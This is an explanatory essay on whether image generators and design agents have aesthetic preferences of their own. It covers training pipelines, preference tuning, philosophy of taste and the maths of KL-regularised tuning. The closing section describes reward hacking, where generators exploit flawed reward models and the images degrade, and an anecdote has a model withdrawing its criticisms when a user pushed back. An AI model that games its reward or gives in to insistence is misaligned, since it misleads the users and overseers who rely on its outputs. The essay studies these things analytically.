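# Do generative image and design systems have aesthetic preferences of their own? The evidence and how to test it

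## What the question means and how these systems are made

Generative image and design systems turn a written request into a picture, a poster or a working web page. Examples include Google's Nano Banana models, which make and edit images, and Claude Design, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that builds page layouts and clickable prototypes. Developers train such systems partly on human judgements of what looks good, so it isn't surprising when people like the results. It is harder to interpret a system that discards its own adequate work.

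A design system may produce a page that meets the user's brief and has no defects, then discard it and start on something that looks quite different. Anthropic described one such run in March 2026. By the ninth round of revision, its language model, Claude, had built a polished landing page for a fictional Dutch art museum. On the tenth, it dropped the page for a walk-through gallery with a checkered floor. People who watch such runs sometimes conclude that the system has taste, though in this case Claude had been instructed to choose after every round between refining the design and trying another look altogether.

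The system may have discarded and replaced the first page because the page fell short of the system's own aesthetic preference. Or training on human ratings may have taught the system to predict well what people would score highly, and it predicted a low score for that page. An observer would see the same behavior in either case, so watching more runs of this kind will not show which explanation is right.

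People in the trade disagree about whether AI models can have taste. In Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, Edwin Chen, who runs the data company Surge, says models with taste will inevitably arrive "very soon". Ben Huffman, who runs the hiring platform Contra, thinks models will never create anything truly tasteful, because "they just don't have a pulse". Both companies sell human experts' judgements to AI developers. The two men may not mean the same thing by taste.

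### How an image generator works

The usual method for making pictures, diffusion, trains a network to turn random noise into an image. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), the technical report on a generator of that name, sets out a common variant known as flow matching. A separate network first compresses each training image into a compact grid of numbers, $z_1$. The training program then draws a grid of pure noise of the same size, $z_0$, picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

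$$z_t = t\,z_1 + (1-t)\,z_0$$

At $t=0$ the blend is all noise, and at $t=1$ it is the picture. The generator, $f_\theta$, receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the image's caption $y$, and has to predict $z_1 - z_0$, the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. Its error is

$$\| f_\theta(z_t, y, t) - (z_1 - z_0) \|^2$$

and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make that error small on average over a very large number of images. To make a new picture, the system starts from fresh noise, puts the user's prompt where the caption used to be, and follows the predicted direction in small steps. The generator in *WeLM-Image* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, takes 50 steps in its standard form and eight in its fast one.

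That error does not measure beauty, so a dull photograph counts as much as a beautiful one, and the network learns from whatever images its developers choose. When a prompt does not specify something, such as the light or the camera angle, the result tends towards what was common among training images with similar captions.

Some products also make drafts before they answer. According to Google's developer documentation, *Nano Banana image generation*, the Gemini 3 image models generate up to two interim images to test composition and logic, and the user gets the last image in the process. This feature is on by default and can't be turned off through the API. Since a commercial image product may abandon drafts as a routine part of how it works, an abandoned draft on its own is weak evidence of taste.

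### How a design agent works

A design agent is a language model with tools. It writes the code for a page rather than producing pixels directly. A browser renders the code, and the model receives a screenshot of the result. The model compares the screenshot with the brief, revises the code and repeats the process. Design agents can also make things other than web pages. Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* mentions a subway-times app and an animation.

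In the museum run, the Anthropic engineer used a generator-evaluator loop. The generator wrote the page, and the evaluator opened the live page, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique. The engineer ran between 5 and 15 rounds per design and used four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality), with the most emphasis on the first two. The engineer also gave the evaluator worked examples of scoring so that its judgements would match the engineer's own. At least some of the taste in that loop therefore came from the engineer.

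### Where taste can enter

Human or machine judgements about appearance enter these systems at many points, most of which users cannot see.

Making these systems begins with choosing training images. The JoyAI-Image developers drew on billions of pictures from professional photography platforms, web crawls and internal collections. A collection with many professional photographs leans towards professional lighting even before anyone rates the images. The WeChat team started with about 5 billion images, kept about 0.6 billion, then set quotas so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

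Captions link words to looks. In both projects, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, helped describe the pictures. The longer JoyAI-Image captions cover lighting, artistic style and atmosphere. Users can later ask for a look by name, or ask to avoid it, only if the captions mention it. Otherwise, the generator may reproduce the look by default, as if all pictures looked that way.

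Developers then filter the images with an aesthetic scorer, a model that rates how good each image looks. The most influential is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores used to train it came mostly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. The non-profit LAION ran the predictor over its collection of 5.86 billion image-text pairs. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored 4.5 or more, and about 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images selected this way. The predictor is still in use. *BlendFusion* (2026), a pipeline for producing synthetic training images, offers it as an optional filter for unappealing renders.

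Newer scorers are often built with only some human ratings, or none. The WeChat team built theirs from pairwise comparisons by humans or by other models. For *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), the developers used a general vision-language model to grade every image for composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression. Of the images that passed checks on text and prompt-following, they kept the top 70% by aesthetic score. About 24.5 million images from two photograph collections passed all the checks, a little under half of those graded. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) filters images without any rater scoring them. Its filter measures how closely an image matches phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph", compares that with the match to a set of negative phrases, and turns the difference into a probability. The taste in that filter comes from whoever wrote the phrases and from the text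 and images from which the vision-language model learned what to associate with "beautiful".

People who score images for training are usually told what to prefer, so their scores partly reflect those instructions. For the later stages of JoyAI-Image's training, annotators scored candidate images on aesthetics (half the weight), density of information (30%) and purity of style (20%). Images that produced an immediate "wow" got top marks for aesthetics, and flat casual snapshots got zero. Annotators who were too generous to dark-toned art photography or undervalued Chinese ink painting went to training sessions to correct this. Figma, which makes design software, has its own designers pick the "great" and "good" examples its models learn from, Fast Company reports. Nick Heiner of Surge told the magazine that the outcome reflects the taste of the people who run the data collection as well as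 that of the experts.

Preference tuning trains a generator to make images that people are likely to prefer. Raters score outputs or choose between them, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then replaces the raters, who could not keep up with the training run. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator towards those that beat the group's average. This push towards high-scoring outputs is called optimisation pressure. The JoyAI-Image developers used one reward model for looks and another for fidelity to the prompt, with a penalty for straying too far from the reference model, which is the generator as it stood before preference tuning. The WeChat team used four rewards, including an aesthetic one learned from comparisons of two images made for the same prompt. Another, for naturalness,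 covers plastic-looking or over-smoothed textures, and the team included it because generated images tend to look artificial.

The look of the images can still change after training, even if the generator doesn't. A language model may rewrite the user's prompt first, and the user may never see the new wording. The JoyAI-Image training data included 1.4 million examples of turning terse descriptions into detailed, stylistically varied ones. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) instructed a language model to alter composition, lighting, camera settings, colour and mood while leaving the content alone. *Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that improves prompts over repeated rounds, warns that the rewriting model may treat a fantastical request as a mistake and "fix" it. An unrequested sunset may therefore come from the rewritten prompt rather than the generator.

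The last component is the system instructions, the text that a product's maker places ahead of every request. The commentary *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* describes those of Claude Design, which specify a fallback style of Helvetica type, whites with a colour saturation below 0.02, and no more than two accent colours. When the brief leaves more room, the instructions require the model to commit to one tone from a list that runs from brutalist to art deco. Small changes in wording can affect the output. Anthropic found that the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the evaluation criteria pushed designs towards a particular look. Despite such instructions, within days of the tool's launch in April 2026, Happy Mag's *Starting from scratch used to be the whole job* noted designers' complaints about a "Claude aesthetic", clean, rounded and slightly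 safe, in work made without much guidance. Nobody can tell from the finished page alone how much of that aesthetic comes from the model and how much from the instructions.

### Four things that look like taste

Someone who says a system has taste may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A system may be able to judge quality, for example by saying which of two layouts is better and why. The vision-language model that graded photographs for *Intern Lumina U2* has some of this ability. But being able to judge quality doesn't imply preferring it, so the model might not pick the better photograph when nobody has asked for a grade.

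A default style is the look that a system produces when the request leaves the look open. A model can be capable of better design than its default style shows. In *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, a guide published by Anthropic, Rajasekaran (2025) says that Claude has strong knowledge of typography and colour theory but falls back on safe choices unless the user encourages something else. This gap suggests that a model's output does not directly reflect its judgement. A default may only reflect what was common in the training data, just as a person's handwriting can slant without the person preferring slanted writing.

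A proxy for ratings is a measurable stand-in for what developers want, such as a predicted score in place of beauty. It is meant to match people's judgments, so when an aesthetic scorer ranks a picture highly and the people whose ratings it predicts find the picture ugly, the scorer is wrong and its developers will try to fix it.

An aesthetic preference is a tendency to choose some appearances over others that holds across occasions, wordings and settings and isn't explained by correctness or usefulness. A choice that reverses when the question is repeated is noise. A choice that depends on a phrase like "museum quality" reflects the phrase at least as much as the system. A model that picks a portrait with five fingers on a hand over one with six is picking the correct picture, and a model that picks the button with higher contrast may be picking the one people can read. Evidence of an aesthetic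 preference is therefore a consistent choice between options that are equally correct and equally useful. Some philosophers would also require felt experience, but this is disputed, and the definition leaves the question open so that experiments can begin without settling it.

The definition also leaves open where the lean came from. People pick up their tastes from parents, teachers and magazines, and those tastes are still preferences. A system could meet the definition even if it learned its lean entirely from raters. Calling the preference the system's *own* is a further claim, which usually rests on the idea that the preference goes beyond what raters reward.

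### Three senses of "beyond what raters reward"

The phrase can refer to origin, meaning that the disposition did not come from the ratings. It might come from the mix of training images, from captions or from a filter made of phrases. Checking this requires access to the training history, which outsiders often lack. Taylor and colleagues note that the documentation for a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion mentions only "a wide variety of data", some of it synthetic and some of it filtered. Ruling out the ratings also proves less than it seems to, because a disposition learned from a million professional photographs still comes from people.

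"Beyond" can also mean disagreement, where the system consistently favours looks that its raters do not. This is easier to test, since raters and system can judge the same pairs of images. But a flawed reward model also produces disagreement, as does a tendency the generator had before preference tuning. The stricter notion of a residual preference therefore covers only the part of a system's consistent choices that remains after subtracting both the raters' judgements and the reference model's tendencies.

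It can also mean that the disposition would persist if the ratings changed. Testing this requires new training, because a finished generator with fixed parameters will keep its look whatever raters come to think. Persistence is also a matter of degree, since enough optimisation pressure in the other direction would probably remove almost any habit. A fair test would measure whether one disposition lasts longer than comparable ones under the same pressure.

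A disposition can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. Suppose that developers train a generator on images selected with a phrase-based filter like the one in *WaiT for the Signal*, with no preference tuning, and that it favours soft evening light whenever the prompt doesn't specify the lighting. The habit passes on origin because no ratings went into it. If the developers then show the generator's pictures to a panel of raters who also like soft evening light, the habit fails on disagreement. Suppose they next tune the generator on the choices of new raters who reward hard midday sun. If the evening light disappears as quickly as the generator's other habits do, it fails on survival too.

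## Arguments about what would make a preference the system's own

A generator that favours evening light whenever the prompt doesn't specify the lighting has a measurable habit. People disagree about whether such a habit could be a preference of the generator's own, mostly because they have different criteria for what counts as a preference. Some hold that whatever a trained system favours is a stand-in for human judgement (the proxy view). Others would accept any stable and general tendency to choose, wherever it came from (the disposition view). Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant look for felt pleasure, or for active engagement with the thing judged. Researchers in computational creativity, the field that builds software to paint, compose and write, look for a system that judges its own work and changes its standards without anyone telling it how.

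### Stand-ins for human judges

The case for the proxy view begins with how developers check their models. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, asks what could serve as the "ground truth" of aesthetics, the reference data a model has to match. The simple answer, he writes, is what people like and how they judge it. One of his examples is Google's Neural Image Assessment, a network that learned to predict visual appeal from collections such as one of over 255,000 images rated by amateur photographers. A high score from that network is a prediction that people will like the image, and if they don't, the score is treated as an error rather than as the network's own preference.

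*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a paper on how people value AI-written text, compares preference tuning to David Hume's account of taste. Hume, an eighteenth-century philosopher, located the standard of taste in the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with long practice and no prejudice. According to the paper, tuning a model on the pooled preferences of thousands of raters applies that standard on an industrial scale. The paper presumes that the raters are experts, but photographers and AI enthusiasts supplied most of the scores behind the LAION predictor, and the JoyAI-Image annotators followed a marking scheme.

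Pooling can also produce a lean that comes entirely from the raters, though no rater has it. Suppose half of the raters give stark black-and-white photographs 10 and saturated ones 0, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone gives soft pastels 6. A scorer that learns the averages will rank pastels highest, with 6 against 5, though they are nobody's favourite. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, a 2025 position paper, argues that this kind of design discards disagreement, which is where unconventional taste would show up. Generators then "beautify" requests for pictures that are meant to be unattractive. When a user asks for an ugly poster and gets a pretty one, a proxy theorist would attribute the result to averaged ratings, though the user may think the system overruled the brief out of taste.

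The proxy view is strongest for scorers, which only predict ratings. A generator also learns from many pictures that nobody scored, so defenders of the proxy view have to count people's decisions about what to photograph and post as human judgements too. *Representing Beauty* (2025) rejects the proxy view, claiming that beauty has an objective, material basis which people perceive subjectively, and that a network exposed to enough images can learn some of that basis. If so, a system could be right when it disagrees with its raters. That would make it a good judge of beauty, but judging beauty well is not the same as having a preference.

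### A stable disposition to choose

The disposition view is close to how economists use the word "preference", to mean the ordering that someone's choices reveal. It also fits how we ordinarily talk about people. If a friend keeps picking out mid-century furniture, in shops and in other people's houses, and we can guess what she'll pick next, we say she likes it without first asking where her taste came from or what she feels when she sees the furniture.

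Stability alone, though, is too easy to achieve to make a preference the system's own. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) reports that people's ratings shifted over time by more than the AI systems' error in predicting them. A trained system stays constant. Those systems were predicting individual people's taste, so the result does not reveal any taste of their own. But if stability were the only criterion, they would wrongly count as having firmer taste than the people they copy.

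Generality is harder to achieve. A program with the single rule "pick the more saturated picture" makes the same choice every time, but it cannot choose between two black typefaces on white. A system that favoured sparse, asymmetrical arrangements in photographs, page layouts and furnished rooms would look much more like it had taste. The disposition view includes no standard for how general a tendency must be to count as a preference. Its defenders can accept that the saturation rule is a very minimal preference, but they would then have to accept that a lot of ordinary software has preferences too.

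### Felt pleasure and engagement

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant held that a judgement of beauty rests on the judge's own feeling of pleasure. Consistent choices alone would therefore not meet his standard. The pleasure must also be disinterested, meaning it neither depends on wanting the object nor makes the judge want it. Kant does not count enjoying a wine as a judgement of beauty, because that is finding it agreeable, or praising a chair for its comfort, because that is calling it good for a purpose. He also excludes the statement that roses in general are beautiful, because it generalises from earlier judgements instead of responding to the rose in front of the speaker.

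An aesthetic scorer works rather like the statement about roses. It has learned which features went with high ratings and applies that pattern to a new picture. Kant denies that a judgement of taste can get its authority from "a collection of votes" and says that authority has to come from the judge's own taste.

The disinterest condition describes a kind of pleasure, so whether a system meets it depends on whether the system feels anything. Having no wish to own the picture is not enough. Working artists sometimes describe their own taste in terms of pleasure too. Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, says he evaluates things by the joy they bring him, using a sense that he developed by making things and "simply existing", and that he can hardly put into words.

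In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen emphasizes activity over feeling. He separates two demands on aesthetic judgement. The acquaintance principle requires judges to experience the thing for themselves, and the autonomy principle requires them to reach the verdict through their own efforts. His example of someone who meets only the first is Brandon, who goes round museums with an audio tour. Brandon looks at each painting the tour mentions, finds each detail it describes and accepts its verdict once he can see what it means. His judgements are accurate, but he never forms a view without a guide, and he doesn't decide where to look or work out an interpretation himself.

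Nguyen doesn't demand this independence in medicine, where he takes the pills his doctor prescribes because the correct answer is what matters. In aesthetic life, he argues, people try to judge correctly for the sake of the looking, comparing and rethinking involved. Asking an expert for the verdict on a painting skips that activity, as looking up the answer to a puzzle does. He also compares aesthetic life to a board game between spouses who both try hard to win but avoid strategy guides, since an uneven contest would spoil the game.

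Nguyen writes about people, but his cases apply fairly well to machines. Training on ratings resembles a very long audio tour, after which the model, unlike Brandon, rates new pictures without a guide. Yet a scorer that turns an image into a number in one pass does not choose what to examine next or try a second reading. A design agent comes closer because it returns to the parts of a page that look wrong, though it does so to finish the page. To meet Nguyen's standard, an agent would have to explore a picture for the sake of exploring it, perhaps continuing when no verdict was required.

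Nguyen's account is contested, and so is its key term, autonomy. In *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy*, Martínez Marín finds the literature unclear about what aesthetic autonomy means. Nguyen considers his requirement stricter than Kant's, because a Kantian judge must feel the pleasure and understand why it is merited but may be led to it by someone else. Brandon might therefore pass Kant's test but fail Nguyen's. A machine that directed its own attention very independently but felt nothing could pass Nguyen's test and fail Kant's.

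### Judging one's own work and changing the standard

Simon Colton builds software that paints and is concerned with how people should assess it. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) imagines an art-lover at an exhibition looking at two paintings of apparently random dots. One artist explains that each dot stands for a friend, with its colour showing how he feels about the friend and its position showing how close they are. The other says he dabbed random colours onto the canvas. The art-lover returns a week later to buy the first painting, can't tell which one it is, and buys neither. Colton thinks this is reasonable because people value a picture partly for how it was made.

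Simon Colton proposes that software must appear skilful, appreciative and imaginative to be called creative. Appreciation is the closest of the three to taste. AARON, a painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, does not meet the appreciation requirement because it cannot judge the value of its own pictures. Cohen looked through the output each morning and decided what to keep. NEvAr, a program that evolves abstract images, meets the requirement when it runs automatically, because it uses a fitness function (a formula that scores each image) to select which images survive.

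By that measure, every generator-evaluator loop shows appreciation, including the one that built the Dutch museum page. Colton thinks that in the long run automated painters should develop their own aesthetic, because human painters rebel against received ideas of beauty and change their own ideas over their careers. He thinks fixing a measure of quality in advance misses the point. In one experiment, he had a second program invent the fitness functions for his painting software, which then composed scenes to suit a standard he had not specified.

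Creative autonomy, a stricter standard introduced in 2010, has three conditions. The system must be able to evaluate a work without asking for anyone's opinion at the time. It must start and guide changes to its standards without being told when or how. Neither its evaluations nor its changes may be purely random. A system can meet the first condition with standards that came from people, just as an apprentice can apply a master's standards when the master is out of the room. The apprentice doesn't meet the second condition until they start changing those standards for reasons other than the master's instructions.

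Under this proposal, the system still learns from people. Learning from many critics forces it to reconcile their judgements, so no single critic can easily steer the result, whereas a program with only one critic can only echo that critic. The proposal also describes some ways a program could form a standard of its own. It could keep a record of past successes and resist any change of standard that would make them worthless. Or it could explain a verdict with a simplified reason and then apply that reason in later verdicts, so that its judgements drift away from those of the people it learned from. These changes would be closer to accidents than to decisions, and in 2010 the scheme was a sketch that nobody had shown to work.

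Many current systems meet the first condition but not the second. In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack had a vision-language model judge pairs of abstract line drawings, and an evolutionary program bred new drawings from the winners. No human took part in the judging. But the user writes the criteria, and one sample prompt tells the model to rank dark blobs lower and reward clear, intricate patterns. A different prompt would give the model a different taste. Krol and McCormack acknowledge that their system borrows an aesthetic from a trained model rather than developing one.

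Graeme Ritchie, whose framework Colton discusses, assesses programs only by what they produce, partly because people usually judge human artists that way and partly because inner processes are hard to observe. Colton's argument also concerns how creative a program seems. He reports, from anecdotal evidence, that people value his software's paintings more when they can watch it add each stroke, apparently because they project thought onto it. Someone who watches a design agent abandon a page may also be projecting thought onto it, so seeing the process can mislead people as well as inform them.

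### The argument from origin

One argument for the proxy view is that the system's disposition belongs to the raters, not the system, because their judgements caused it. This conclusion follows only with the further premise that a disposition is not one's own if other people's judgements produced it.

That premise would also mean that most human taste is not people's own. Arielli points out that millions of years of evolution tuned human perception, and that class and the wish to stand apart from others influence what counts as kitsch. A woman who winces at a framed sunset may have learned that reaction from people she wanted to resemble, but it is still her own.

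A defender of the argument can reply that evolution has no intentions, while developers deliberately tune a generator to please raters. This difference is real, but it doesn't separate machines from people, since parents and art teachers also try to pass on their taste. When a teacher succeeds, we say that the pupil has the teacher's taste, meaning that the pupil now has it too.

A better reply is that people can revise a taste against the pressures that formed it. Nguyen used to live on TV dinners and fast food and liked anything crunchy and salty. Then he travelled with a friend who knew more about food. When he returned to his small town, the burgers and fish sticks had lost their appeal. He kept his new taste even though everything around him catered to the old one and he had to go a long way for a satisfying meal. Colton mentions the painter Willem de Kooning, who made a few exquisite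 drawings in the style of Ingres and then said he would go crazy if he kept doing it.

For a machine to do the same, its standards would have to be able to change after training, which rules out a generator with fixed parameters and no lasting memory. The change couldn't be random drift, and it couldn't come from an instruction or new ratings, since then people would be shaping the system again. The new standard would also have to last in conditions where the old one scored better, as Nguyen's did among the burgers. A generator that keeps producing evening light through retraining doesn't qualify, because it has kept an old habit rather than revised it.

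A system might also need a motive to revise its standards. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard argues that creativity requires both agency and curiosity, meaning a drive to seek knowledge and understanding, and that contemporary AI models lack both. Nguyen went on the trip and kept tasting things, but a system capable of revising its standards might never start because it has no interest in what else there is to like. However, Brainard is writing about creativity, and many people have settled tastes and little curiosity about alternatives.

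The rejoinder also has a problem, because people revise a taste using other standards that came from somewhere too. In Nguyen's case, some came from the friend. If outside influence disqualifies a revision, no person has ever truly revised a taste. If it doesn't, a machine may also draw on learned standards, and the question is how much the machine contributed, for example whether it sought out new examples and kept some while dropping others.

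A taste doesn't have to change to be someone's own. A man who likes the same wallpaper at 70 as he did at 10 has a taste in wallpaper, so at most the ability to revise it could matter. The argument from origin therefore doesn't prove that no trained system can have preferences of its own. It does support the narrower claim that there is little point in attributing a disposition to the system if it only ever follows the raters' preferences.

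### Rejection and pushback

In November 2026, Alberto Romero argued in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, that taste lies mainly in what a person rejects. He writes that people with good taste find the overwhelming majority of things intolerable. His evidence is a series of insults between great writers. For instance, Tolstoy felt "repulsion and tedium" on reading *Hamlet* and *Macbeth*, reread Shakespeare's best plays many times, and disliked them more as he aged.

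Romero thinks AI companies can't sell such intolerance, because their products succeed by accommodating everybody and a model that despised a customer's favourite film would lose the customer. The models therefore adapt to each user. If a model prefers spring when it talks to one person and autumn when it talks to another, he says, "then it likes neither". He cares about how well a judgement withstands conflict, however forcefully the model first states it.

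Romero tried this on his own essay, sending it to Anthropic's model Fable 5.2, which immediately found five flaws. After he replied with what he calls arguments and vibes, the model withdrew every criticism and wrote that it had judged too quickly.

The anecdote is weaker evidence than it seems, because Romero also says that none of the five criticisms survived the slightest scrutiny. If so, the model was right to drop them, as a critic with excellent taste would have done. To test whether the model was simply deferring to him, Romero would have needed to push back on a sound criticism as well, or to push back without giving any arguments. It was also a single exchange, and it was about prose. A model trained to be polite might concede a point in conversation and still pick the same picture when it next had to choose.

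Resistance to argument can't be sufficient for taste, because a fixed scoring formula has it too. The LAION predictor will give the same photograph the same score whatever arguments anyone makes. Rejecting a lot of work isn't sufficient either, since a developer can make an evaluator as harsh as desired by editing its instructions. The kind of rejection also matters. A model in a forced choice has to reject one option, which shows only how it ranks the two, whereas Romero's tasteful person would sometimes reject both.

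A preference doesn't have to resist all change to be the system's own. Nguyen's palate changed with better food, and Arielli describes people who start out liking ornament and later find it overdone. If a viewer who dislikes a painting comes round because a friend points out something in the composition, that seems like taste. Coming round because the friend keeps repeating "you're wrong" does not. A useful requirement is therefore that the judgement should respond to what someone points out in the picture but hold against mere insistence. A formula fails because it doesn't respond to what is pointed out, and an obliging chatbot fails because it gives in to insistence. Someone who gives in to a forceful friend at dinner but goes on buying the same kind of painting still has a preference, so choices should count for more than what is said under pressure.

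Philosophers disagree about whether rejection is central. Nguyen finds value in reaching a negative verdict through careful attention, but displeasure plays little part in Kant's account of beauty. Romero concedes that nothing intrinsic to AI rules out discernment. His claim is about what companies will choose to sell, and one reader commented that he had in effect explained how to give a model taste. A company that used his method would be training the model to stick to its judgments, and someone could object that this persistence came from training.

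### What a test could observe

If the proxy view is right, a test should find no consistent preference in a system's choices beyond what its training ratings explain, and retraining on different ratings should change those choices to match. Defenders of the view would have to say beforehand what result would count against it, because otherwise they could attribute any remaining preference to a faulty proxy and no experiment could refute the view.

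The disposition view is the easiest to test. On this view, a system has a preference if and only if it leans the same way when someone rewords the question, swaps the order of the options or moves from photographs to page layouts, and its earlier choices predict its later ones. Passing this test doesn't show whether the preference goes beyond what raters reward.

Creative autonomy would show up only over time, as a shift in the system's standards that nobody requested, that isn't random and that doesn't simply copy one critic. An observer can't establish this just by watching the system, because a hidden change to the system instructions could produce a shift that looks the same. The observer also needs a record of the system's inputs, including instructions, feedback and updates, which outsiders usually lack.

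Parts of Nguyen's account are observable too. A tester could check whether an agent chooses where to look, returns to a picture with a new interpretation, and keeps exploring when no task depends on it. It is harder to establish whether the agent explores for the sake of exploring, since training could have rewarded long inspection.

No behavioural test can establish whether a model feels pleasure. Language models learn from text in which huge numbers of people say that pictures delighted them, so a model would be likely to produce such a sentence whether or not it felt anything. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compared how people and GPT, Claude and Gemini evaluated images, and found both agreement and divergence. It leaves the link between those evaluations and any underlying preferences in the models for later work. Examining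 a model's internal states might reveal more than observing its behaviour. Arielli suggests that aesthetic pleasure could be defined functionally, for example as a state that arises when a pattern balances the familiar against the uncertain, and researchers could search for a state with that role. Finding one wouldn't show whether it felt like anything, which a Kantian would still want to know.

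## Experiments that change what a generator is rewarded for

Developers test the proxy view, often unintentionally, whenever they tune copies of one generator on different rewards. The results are easy to misread because preference tuning can work exactly as designed and still leave a generator favouring a look that most raters do not favour.

### What ideal tuning produces

Ratings often arrive as choices between two images made for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each image $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ for the prompt $y$, and assumes that the chance of a rater picking $x_1$ over $x_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

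$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y))}}$$

With no gap, the chance that a rater picks B over A is 50%. If 60% of raters pick B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. The gap is the same whether 60% of raters always pick B or every rater picks B 60% of the time.

Developers then change the generator so that its images earn more reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference model. Let $p(x|y)$ be the probability that the generator makes image $x$ for prompt $y$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x|y)$ the reference model's probability. Training tries to maximise

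$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(x|y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|y)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward. The average in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from the reference model. It is zero when both models give every image the same probability and positive otherwise. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

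To find the best $p$, put both terms under one average:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(x|y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all images, so it isn't a set of probabilities yet. Dividing it by its total, $Z(y)$, makes it one:

$$p^*(x|y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x|y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(y)}$$

The objective is then $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, plus $\beta \ln Z(y)$, which doesn't depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $p$ equals $p^*$. An ideally tuned generator therefore makes each image with its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

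Suppose the reference model makes pictures in style A three times as often as in style B, and 60% of raters prefer B. With $\beta = 1$, tuning multiplies B's probability by 1.5 relative to A's, so the tuned generator still makes A twice as often as B. The surplus of A comes from the reference model, and tuning has reduced it. Someone who compared only the tuned generator's output with the ratings might wrongly conclude that the generator prefers A and that this preference resisted tuning.

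With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, about 58. The tuned generator now makes B about 19 times as often as A, or 95% of the time, so the four raters in ten who prefer A rarely see it. A mild majority preference has made the output nearly uniform, although no rater had a strong preference and the reward model made no mistake. The output would match the raters' 60–40 split only if $\beta$ were about 0.27, and the objective isn't designed to produce that value.

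How uniform a generator's output looks therefore depends partly on an engineering setting. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, complain that developers have to find the strength of the KL penalty by trial and error. The value of $\beta$ also means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. In practice, training usually stops before it reaches the optimum.

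Still, an investigator can use the formula to account for the parts of a generator's behaviour that come from the raters' judgements and the reference model's habits. In the example with $\beta = 1$, it predicts two pictures in style A for each one in style B. If the generator made four, the unexplained factor of two could be a residual preference, but the investigator would first need to know how close training came to the optimum and how accurate the reward was.

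Two methods from 2023 brought this approach to diffusion models. DDPO generates images, scores them, and makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely. Its rewards included an aesthetic scorer (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*). Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. This is possible because rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives $r = \beta \ln(p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$, and $Z$ cancels when one image's reward is subtracted from another's. The reference model and $\beta$ remain in the equation.

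### When the reward model is wrong

In the example above, the reward model predicted the raters perfectly. Now suppose the reference model also makes a garish, oversaturated look, C, in 1% of its pictures. Only 27% of raters would pick C over A, so its true reward is 1 below A's. The reward model has seen few pictures like it and wrongly places it 0.8 above A. Setting A's reward at zero, the formula gives these results:

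| Generator | Style A | Style B | Style C | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 74.2% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Tuned, $\beta = 1$ | 65.4% | 32.7% | 2.0% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Tuned, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.7% | 31.8% | 66.5% | 0.66 | −0.54 |

Gentle tuning improves the pictures by both measures. Strong tuning exploits the reward model's mistake, and a look that was rare at the start grows to two-thirds of the output. This is reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as rewards going up while people judge the images to be worse.

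Something similar happens in real training runs. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained a generator using rewards from HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The rewards kept rising, but at around step 160 image quality collapsed and the images became severely oversaturated. When the rewards came from a different model, UnifiedReward, they also rose, but the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style.

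The paper attributes part of the problem to how GRPO, the training method, compares images. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, then divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. Two images that score 0.30 and 0.31 therefore influence the generator as much as two that score 0.1 and 0.9. Once all the images in a group are about equally good, training rewards differences that mean nothing to a viewer.

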